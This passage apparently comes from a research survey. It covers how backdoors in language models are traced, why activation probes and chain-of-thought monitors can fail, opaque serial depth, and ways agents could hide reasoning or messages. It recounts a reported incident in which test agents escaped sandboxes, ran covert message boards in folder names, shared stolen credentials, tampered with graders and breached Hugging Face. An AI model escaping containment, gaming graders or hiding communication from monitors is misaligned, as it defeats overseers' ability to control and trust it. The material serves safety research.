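Attention at layer 17 does not fit neatly into this scheme. Restoring its output recovered about 22% of the effect on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not determine what the attention at this layer does.

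The recovery figures for the top ten early heads, the attention at layer 17 and the final MLP add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. Restoring the final MLP's clean output also restores whatever the early heads contributed to it, so its 62% measures how much of the effect passes through the MLP rather than how much begins there.

### Was the last position a bottleneck?

Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch. When the researchers made the corrupted activations by replacing the phrase with common English words instead of random noise, the corruption removed about 95% of the effect. They conclude that the circuit runs through a single position, with no parallel route.

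Part of this result follows from the set-up. The prompt ends with the phrase, so the last position holds the phrase's ninth token. Corrupting that position in the first few layers destroys part of the phrase before the model has assembled it, which would stop the switch even if information from the other eight tokens was about to move to a different position. In the late layers, corrupting it disrupts whatever the model was going to write. With random noise, six of ten sample outputs contained nonsense such as repeated characters or fragments of code. The researchers did not measure how much the intervention damages ordinary French.

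In another experiment, restoring only the last position in a corrupted run recovered almost nothing in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. In a separate experiment, corrupting the other eight positions of the phrase had little effect from layer 28 onward. These results suggest that the model gathers the signal early and that, near the end, the last position alone carries it.

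The middle of the mechanism is less clear. When the researchers blocked attention to the phrase's tokens, they found that layers 0 and 17 were critical. If the last position still collects something from the phrase at layer 17, it cannot have been a complete bottleneck at layer 10. The boundaries of the assembly phase also depend on how the researchers corrupted the phrase. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they used noise, but 47% when they used ordinary words. They attribute the gap to the noise leaving the later assembly heads without coherent input.

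The test also covers only the first French token. Once the model has written some French, later positions can attend to that text, so the switch doesn't have to pass through the original position.

### Why the probes missed it

Kulumba and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary sentences in French and English. The triggered prompt contains only English followed by Latin, so "English" was a reasonable classification given that training. A monitor for this backdoor would have to detect that the model is about to change language. The study does not report a probe trained on prompts with the trigger phrase, which would have directly tested whether a probe can detect the coming change.

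The probes also had very little training data. Thirty pairs give 60 examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels, and many different directions will work. The probes still recognised new French text at every layer, so they had learned a real difference between the languages. But the training data did not determine which of the many differences between French and English they would use. Shallow nonlinear classifiers also failed, so a more flexible probe for the same property would probably not have solved the problem.

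According to the paper's abstract, the signal travels in a subspace "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the natural French direction. To check this, the researchers subtracted the English activations from the French ones in each pair and measured how well the 30 resulting vectors agreed. The vectors defined a clear direction only in layers 0–5. The researchers concede that layers 16–29, which include those where the probes failed most clearly, had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

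Even a right angle between a signal and a probe would not be strong evidence of a special hiding place, because most unrelated signals are nearly orthogonal to any given probe. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 means a right angle.

Even so, the middle layers carried information that had a causal effect but was not, in the previous section's terms, usable by the language probes. The paper goes further and concludes that any defence relying on language-like activations in the middle layers will miss this class of backdoor. However, its limitations section acknowledges that the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with one type of harmless trigger, and that attempts to trace a second trigger, for German, gave unusable results.

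### A second map of the same trigger

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, found more overlap between the phrase and ordinary French. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so the studies are not independent, but their methods differ. The earlier study compared the real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length and ranked attention heads by how much they increased the probability of a French or German continuation. It then ranked the heads again using ordinary foreign-language text with no trigger.

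The researchers compared the top ten heads on each list using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads. If the lists share X heads, the index is

J = X / (20 − X)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance alone would give less than 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing language machinery. They suggest monitoring heads known to control a behaviour, and warn that detectors which look for abnormal activations may miss the trigger because it works through normal components.

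Depth may explain how a signal could pass through ordinary language heads and still go undetected by language probes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads most clearly shared between the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes failed most clearly in layers 17–26. The signal might have its own format in the middle layers and take on a more ordinary one near the end. The probes at the final layer did classify the triggered text as French, which fits this account. Neither paper tests the idea.

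The maps also disagree in places. Kulumba and colleagues found their largest attention effect at layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues also found an influential head in that layer, common to the French and German triggers, but the heads they highlight for French are in later layers. The two papers used different comparison prompts and different measures of success, either of which could change the ranking. Anyone monitoring the mechanism would have to choose between these maps or cover both.

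Removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that they developed several routes for predicting it. A monitor on the shared heads might therefore miss a French signal that took another route.

### The reply from supporters of handoffs

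Supporters of handoff monitoring can reply that Kulumba and colleagues found the mechanism only because they already knew the trigger. Patching compares runs that a developer cannot set up without knowing the trigger, and a developer who does know it can filter it out of prompts without mapping any heads.

They can also say that the bottleneck was real even though this probe missed it. By the late layers, the signal was at one known position, and a probe trained on triggered prompts might have found it there. The ordinary language probes did find it in the final layer, before the model had written a word of French, but this is of little practical use because a monitor at that point could read the next word instead. Barez and colleagues mention a more encouraging case, a model that Anthropic researchers trained to insert security flaws into code when the year in the prompt was 2024. Linear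 probes predicted whether that backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

The reply is a strong objection to using tracing to discover unknown backdoors, but it defends probes less well, because training a probe on triggered prompts also requires knowing the trigger. If nobody knows it, the developer has to train the probe on something more general, such as examples of harmful intent, and hope that the backdoor produces a similar pattern. The French probes took roughly this approach, and they failed in the middle layers.

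Noticing the failure didn't require a circuit either. The model wrote French while the probes indicated English, so comparing the two was enough. That comparison wouldn't be possible for misconduct that leaves no visible sign in the output, and knowledge of the mechanism could help most in those cases. For instance, it might reveal that a signal bypasses the monitored point, as some computations in Claude models bypass the workspace.

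Much of what a monitor's designer could learn from the French backdoor came from simple tests. One corruption test and one probe per layer were enough to show that the language probes could not be trusted in the middle layers. The head-by-head analysis explained how the model assembled the phrase, but it would not have changed the decision to distrust the probes in those layers.

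## The case for monitoring written reasoning and messages

The backdoor in Gaperon-8B was easy to notice because its effect appeared in the text, which people and other models can read without training a probe. The case for monitoring text also rests on the claim that a long enough computation in a transformer has to pass through written tokens. The best-known statement of this argument is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

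### Why long computations pass through text

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a 32-layer model can do one step per layer. Each layer takes its input from the layers below, so the model can complete at most 32 steps at the first position. Adding positions lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't lengthen this chain. For example, attention at a second position can fetch the result of step 20 from the first position no earlier than layer 21. That leaves 12 layers, so the chain still ends at step 32.

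To reach step 33, the model has to write a token and read it back at the first layer. The whole task therefore takes at least four runs, with at least three written tokens between them. In practice it would probably take many more, because a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position can hold 65,536 bits.

Only these long chains must pass through text, because a shorter computation can move between positions through attention without being written down.

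The position paper argues that monitoring written reasoning matters for safety because the most severe harms, such as sabotage by a model that is avoiding detection, probably take a lot of planning. It proposes an "externalized reasoning property", which holds that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The architecture supports the first claim, but the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write by imitating people.

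Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. The paper calls this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity, and describes it as useful but less robust, since a model could lose the tendency or override it. According to the paper, nobody knows how much necessity and propensity each contribute to the success of current monitors.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

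Models differ in how long a computation they can run before it must pass through an interpretable step, such as a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, measures this limit as opaque serial depth.

Counting layers would be a crude measure, because one layer may do much more than another. The researchers instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path, and the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f:

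depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size, because a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow. To calculate opaque depth, the researchers mark some points in the circuit as interpretable and measure depth only between those points.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

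| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Suppose software runs this network ten times and feeds each output into the next run. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if every output is a readable token, but it can reach 90 if the outputs are numbers that nobody can interpret.

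For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper bounds on circuit depth, since finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable. The bound for the model with 1 billion parameters is 4370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, which comes to 4,490 at its maximum length. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter model is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as high despite 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the larger model's text adds 20 operations to its bound.

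Changes in a model's design can affect the length of its longest opaque path far more than changes in its size. Recurrent layers pass a hidden state from each token to the next, so the path grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state, rather than a token, back into the first layer, and each such "thought" lets the path run through all the layers again. If a model can store uninterpretable memories and return to them later, the path's length has no limit.

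All these figures depend on what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets a stricter standard. It counts an output as interpretable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, developers have not added new kinds of output since, and they have not modified the model to treat its tokens as a code for other data. Feeding the model the sum of several token vectors fails the test, because the model never received such a sum in pretraining.

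Anyone who knows the architecture and training plan can apply this standard before training begins. The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning can never make a chain of thought fail the standard, even if it makes the text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth by this measure mostly follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly. They expect slow growth to continue with standard transformers, but they expect a large jump with designs such as the "full-bandwidth transformer", which can carry a hidden state forward through its entire text.

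A dispute over OpenAI's Astra model showed how much a figure for computational depth can leave unresolved. In September 2026, safety researchers said that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 position paper. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he responded to concerns about the architecture by saying that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

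Yet OpenAI acknowledges a "decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability" in the model's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The two statements are compatible because depth limits how long a chain of silent steps can be, but a model may learn to use the same depth much more efficiently.

### What a reader can recover from the text

The text so far is a true cut between one step and the next, because software could delete every stored activation and recompute it from that text. As with the other cuts, this guarantees only that the information is present in the text.

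Suppose a model chooses one of four plans and starts its next sentence with "I'll begin", "I'll start", "Let me begin" or "Let me start", depending on the plan. The choice of opening carries two bits, enough to identify the plan. A later run of the same model could act on that information, while a monitor would see only a harmless phrase. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that a model could give its tokens meanings that people cannot decode. It argues that pretraining on human text makes models use words roughly as people do. That is a good reason to expect readable text, but it doesn't prove that a particular text is complete.

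Monitoring can also fail in a simpler way, without the model using coded language. A model fixing a complicated program may have to write out pages of innocent reasoning, but the decision to leave a security hole in the program may take only a few steps, which can stay in the activations. The position paper likewise warns that incriminating reasoning may stay hidden even on hard tasks, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

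### How well monitoring has worked

In the tests the position paper cites, models often stated their intentions outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". According to the paper, this happens because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without scoring the reasoning. Such training gives a model an incentive to hide misconduct in its answer, but no direct incentive to hide it in its chain of thought.

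OpenAI researchers tested monitors more systematically in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. At a threshold of 0, the toy monitor from the first section caught 75% of bad cases and passed 80% of harmless ones, so it would score 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

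*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The second finding fits the serial-depth argument but is weak evidence for it, because a longer text gives a monitor more material to examine whether or not the model needed to write it.

The most prominent case outside a designed test is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and ran them in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access. Starting on 8 July, agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They searched for solutions to their test tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models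 and datasets. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Before the incident, such monitoring had focused on internal coding work, not research tests like these.

The statement is plausible, since some of the models had tried to trick their tests' automated graders by tampering with their outputs or message logs, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about this in their chains of thought. But the statement is a retrospective judgement by the company that built the monitor, made when its staff knew what to look for, and the report gives no false positive rate.

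It is also unclear how much the written reasoning added, because OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well. The company separately tried "auto-review", in which another model checks certain tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The incident also did not test monitoring on a model that was trying to hide from people, since OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

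Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. When misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI's chronology also supports the objection. On 27 June, a conventional security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

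OpenAI has since changed its procedure as well as its monitor. It now expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common.

OpenAI also monitors more than text. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI system with activation probes as its lowest layer. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further automated investigation.

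### The lifecycle study

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability. The study used two indirect measures: no-CoT capability, which is how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can deliberately shape its chain of thought.

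The case for reading a model's text weakens as either measure rises. With higher no-CoT capability, fewer tasks force the model to write its reasoning down, and higher controllability makes the reasoning it does write less trustworthy.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows one way to measure how difficult a question models can answer without written reasoning. It rates each question's difficulty both by the time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, and by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. A model's horizon is the difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly.

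OpenAI found that no-CoT reasoning improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. The base model is the model after pretraining, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a written chain of thought.

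The finding on perplexity is the more troubling one for supporters of text monitoring, because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining. Developers could agree to avoid latent reasoning and still lose monitorability just by building better models. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same correlation and urges all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before writing a token, and argues that such changes can raise no-CoT ability further.

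OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase the other measure, controllability. This appears to conflict with a March 2026 study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, which found that controllability rose with model size but fell with more reinforcement learning. The study asked models to solve problems while obeying a rule about their reasoning, such as thinking through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring.

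Both findings may be right, since training runs differ in what they reward, and the November finding is only that reinforcement learning can have this effect. But the reassuring result from March evidently does not always hold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception at the time. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the model had unusually strong control over its chain of thought, and that nobody knew because the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model.

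Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, helps to separate the effects of reinforcement learning in general from those of training that acts directly on the reasoning. Google analysed a small experimental run of training that acted directly on the reasoning, looking for reward hacks, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate.

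Training directly on the reasoning may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as another representation the model learns in order to produce its output, so nothing ensures that it contains what a monitor needs. The paper proposes further training that encourages the text to retain as much information as possible about the output. In model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it or penalised what a monitor could see, the method substantially restored monitorability. It also improved the performance of activation probes on models that had not been degraded. This suggests that loss of monitorability is partly reversible, although a model organism with a known fault is easier to repair than a model that has learned to conceal something nobody is looking for.

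OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. They measure what a model can do rather than what it will do, so a model with high controllability might still reason openly. The company still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them to be more intelligent, which matches the trend AISI reported in December 2026.

### Messages between agents

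The same argument applies to teams of agents, where the only thing one agent passes to another is often a written message. A monitor can detect misconduct in that message and also hold the message back before the second agent acts on it.

The events before the Hugging Face breach show how monitoring agents' messages could have helped. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not find a file and left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after agents had compromised it, but from 8 July agents created a new board by writing messages in folder names. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials there, which made them available to agents working on other tests. Removing that post might not have prevented the breach, but it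 would have closed one route by which a discovery in one test spread to the others.

The messages were legible, and people saw some of them. An internal team observed message-board activity around 26 May, and responders came across it again in late June. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Readable messages are of little use if nobody is assigned to read them. The agents had also moved their messages to a place that OpenAI had not set up for communication, so logging the official channel between agents would have missed the whole exchange.

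OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began with legitimate training in which agents collaborated through an official tool. It reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Reading the agents' reasoning helped to uncover messages that a monitor on the official channel would have missed.

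Designs that let agents exchange activations would remove this kind of evidence. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes several possibilities. Agents might send each other hidden vectors directly or store shared memories as hidden vectors. An agent might also receive part of another agent's KV cache, the store of keys and values that attention uses to read earlier positions. It could then attend to the other agent's internal state much as it attends to its own earlier text.

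Passing vectors instead of text is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token, and the sender doesn't have to put its results into words. A log of the exchanged vectors would be complete, but a monitor would again need probes or some other tool to read it.

Opaque serial depth does not fully capture this risk. If one 32-layer agent reads another's cache, attention at layer 20 of the second agent reads what the first had computed by layer 20, so the longest path still runs through about 32 layers. Redwood Research notes that sharing caches could allow worrying hidden communication while barely increasing the depth. Readable text can also hide information. Sheffield and colleagues would not count a message as an interpretable bottleneck if developers had trained the sender to encode its activations in it, even if every word were English.

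Redwood asks AI companies for three kinds of disclosure:

- Regular, externally verified reports on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication. Opaque serial depth would be the basic measure, and companies would ideally also state whether agents exchange vectors, share hidden memories or read each other's caches.
- Evidence about how monitorable their models are. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.
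- A published policy on which designs would cause concern, what tests would show that such a design is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products, provided they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes matters because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements to the evaluator might be enough, without outsiders seeing the architecture.

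As an additional or alternative measure, Redwood suggests comparing how much a new method improves reasoning without a chain of thought with how much it improves ability overall. This would help separate the effect of designs that favour hidden reasoning from the general gains from better pretraining.

The proposal would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. A separate proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asks for four indicators: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much better they do when they can read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

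## Whether a model's layers divide into stages with a narrow point between them

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on monitors that read activations. Those would be easiest to place if a model's layers formed separate stages, each passing a compact result to the next. The best-known account of such stages comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who propose that language models of many kinds work through four:

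| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention strongly favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning in context | Probes for word meaning improve, but the next word is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, appear from about the midpoint |
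| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and features that the model no longer needs | "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, become more common than prediction neurons |

The researchers used the logit lens to track how the prediction formed. This method applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting predictions stayed very uncertain through the first half of the model and then moved steadily towards the final answer. Probes for whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences were most accurate in the middle layers. The model had therefore computed a good deal of information about the text before its prediction became definite.

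### Deleting and swapping layers

The account grew out of an experiment on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues either deleted one layer, so that the stream passed that point unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

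That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting.

The residual stream helps to explain why swapping can work. Suppose the stream is h on entering two neighbouring layers, which add f and g to it. The two orders give

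normal: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If each layer changes the stream only slightly, or in directions that do not affect the other layer, then g(h + f(h)) is close to g(h), and both orders give roughly h + f(h) + g(h). The two layers are in effect running in parallel on the same input. If the second layer depended on receiving the first layer's output in a fixed format, swapping them would break the model.

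Lad and colleagues found blocks of adjacent layers with similar activations, which fits their account, but the swaps suggest that one block changes gradually into the next. These models seem to have no strict interface in the middle where one stage ends and another begins.

The result is an average, however, and with a loss of 5–28%, some behaviours could easily still depend on a particular layer. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects specific to some kinds of token. A model could work without a layer on most text and still need it for one behaviour, much as Gaperon-8B needed attention at layer 17 to switch to French.

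### What later work confirmed and changed

The first stage has the most direct support. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model at all. They split the score that decides how much the current token i attends to an earlier token j into six terms, one of which depends on the content of both tokens:

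T = e_i · W · e_j / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the vectors for the two tokens, W combines the weights of one attention head, and the σ's are scaling factors. A large T means the head favours that pair. For the fragment "tarian", the highest-scoring earlier token in one head was "Liber", which completes "Libertarian". For "Jackson", another head ranked "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. That head distinguished real pairs from other combinations with an average AUROC of 0.88, though only three of the layer's twelve heads scored above 0.75. Separate position terms favoured nearby tokens regardless of their content.

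The analysis uses only the model's weights, so the result can't depend on which prompts the researchers chose. But it covers only one layer of a 2019 model, and most newer models encode position differently.

Further work has broadly supported the later stages. Lad and colleagues extended their analysis from 11 models to 16, and prediction neurons still appeared around the midpoint. Two pruning studies from 2024 found that removing late layers, apart from the last, does less damage than removing earlier ones, so the robust region may extend well beyond the middle.

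*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers differently, into three phases. Tokens exchange information broadly in roughly the first 20% of the layers and much less from there to about 85% of the way through. The remaining layers refine the prediction, using attention focused on a few positions. The second boundary is close to where Lad and colleagues found prediction neurons most common. The first boundary is abrupt, and in Pythia-410M it always falls at layer 5, whatever the prompt. The size of a single token's vector changes at this boundary, which matters a great deal for claims that the middle layers are narrow.

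### Measuring how much of the stream a model uses

The residual stream of a standard transformer has the same width at every depth, for example 4,096 numbers, because each layer adds its output to the stream and vectors must have the same length to be added. Any bottleneck must therefore come from how the model uses that space. If all the vectors at some layer varied along only ten directions, ten numbers would be enough to describe each one.

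One way to look for this is matrix-based entropy. Take a set of vectors, find the directions along which they spread, and let p₁, p₂, … be each direction's share of the total. Then

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and exp(S) is roughly the number of directions in use. Four directions with equal shares give exp(S) = 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, exp(S) falls to about 1.2.

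In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to the tokens within a single prompt. In Pythia models, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, a pattern now known as a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads text in both directions, showed little compression, but an image model trained to predict the next patch had a valley. Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to training a model to predict what comes next. They also found that the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training, which they take as support for the detokenization account.

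Intrinsic dimension is a more local measure. It estimates how many independent directions are needed to describe the vectors around a given point. On a flat sheet, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically much farther away than its nearest, but in a space of many dimensions the two distances are almost equal. A common estimator uses this fact:

d = 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the second neighbour is typically 65% farther away, d is about 2. If it is only 5% farther away, d is about 20.

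Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used a refined method to measure intrinsic dimension in five models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. They collected the last token's vector from thousands of short passages. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early-to-middle layers, mostly between layers 6 and 20, though one model's peak came between layers 17 and 23. The peak was much smaller for shuffled text and absent in untrained models. Around the same layers, probes became poor at recovering surface details such as sentence length and good at classifying grammar and meaning.

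Other researchers have found the same shape. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) calls it a "hunchback", and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also found a second, late peak in some models. In six models with 768 to 2,048 numbers per position, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a maximum of only about 19–22 dimensions, or 1–3% of the width.

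### Why one measure dips where another peaks

In overlapping layers, the entropy measurements suggest that the model is compressing its representations, while the intrinsic-dimension measurements suggest that it is expanding them. The results differ mainly because the studies compared different vectors. Skean and colleagues found the dip in entropy by comparing tokens within one prompt, while the intrinsic-dimension studies compared the last tokens of many prompts. Tokens within a prompt could become more alike while the representations of different prompts moved apart.

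Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more specific cause. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They prove that this alone must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. The largest direction's share of the total is then at least

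p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. Then c is about 1,001, and one direction takes up at least 99.9% of the total even if α is zero. The other 999 vectors could be as varied as they like and the entropy would still be close to zero.

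The researchers tested this by removing the MLP output that makes the first token's vector so large. In Llama 3 8B, removing it in the first layer kept entropy at about 0.4–0.5 bits, when it normally falls to 0.02. In models where the vector grows in several steps, they had to remove every step to eliminate the valley. Since the huge vector is much the same for every prompt, the valley is poor evidence that the model has condensed the prompt's content into a few numbers.

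Most of the conflict between entropy and intrinsic dimension disappears when both are measured on the same vectors. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured both on the last tokens of 10,000 prompts in three language models. The two followed very similar curves, rising in the early layers and falling later.

Global and local measures of dimension can still differ, because a global measure describes the whole set of vectors and a local one describes small neighbourhoods. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of a helix. One number is enough to specify a position along it, but the whole curve spans three dimensions. Something similar may happen in language models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time spans, found that local dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while a global measure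 rose.

Schulte and Rügamer also argue against taking the estimates literally. A transformer's layers are too smooth to increase the true dimension of a set of points, just as bending and stretching a thread cannot turn it into a sheet. The true dimension therefore can't rise in the early layers, although the estimates do. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and each produces an isolated point. The estimators also fall far short of the true value when it is large. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the curves instead reflect how evenly the vectors spread over different directions.

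An estimate of 20 therefore doesn't mean that 20 numbers could replace the 4,096. Other measures of capacity have not shown a consistent narrow layer either. In Llama 3.2-1B, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a position's vector held more information at deeper layers. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of features grew in the early layers, shrank in the middle ones and then grew again.

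The broadest survey suggests that activations often spread across the largest share of available directions in the middle layers. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) examined 58 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, Kim counted how many directions it took to reconstruct the activations inside the MLP with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available directions than the outer thirds. Most exceptions were small models or came from particular families, including Llama 3 and Mistral.

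These activations are not the residual stream, but in six models Kim also measured what the MLP adds to the stream and again found higher values in the middle layers. Kim then shrank four models, giving each layer a width in proportion to its measured need. For Qwen3-8B, this beat equal widths by an average of 2.3 percentage points across five benchmarks. In all four models, giving the most width to the layers that needed the least did worst. The measurement therefore captures something the models use, and it is evidence against a bottleneck in the middle.

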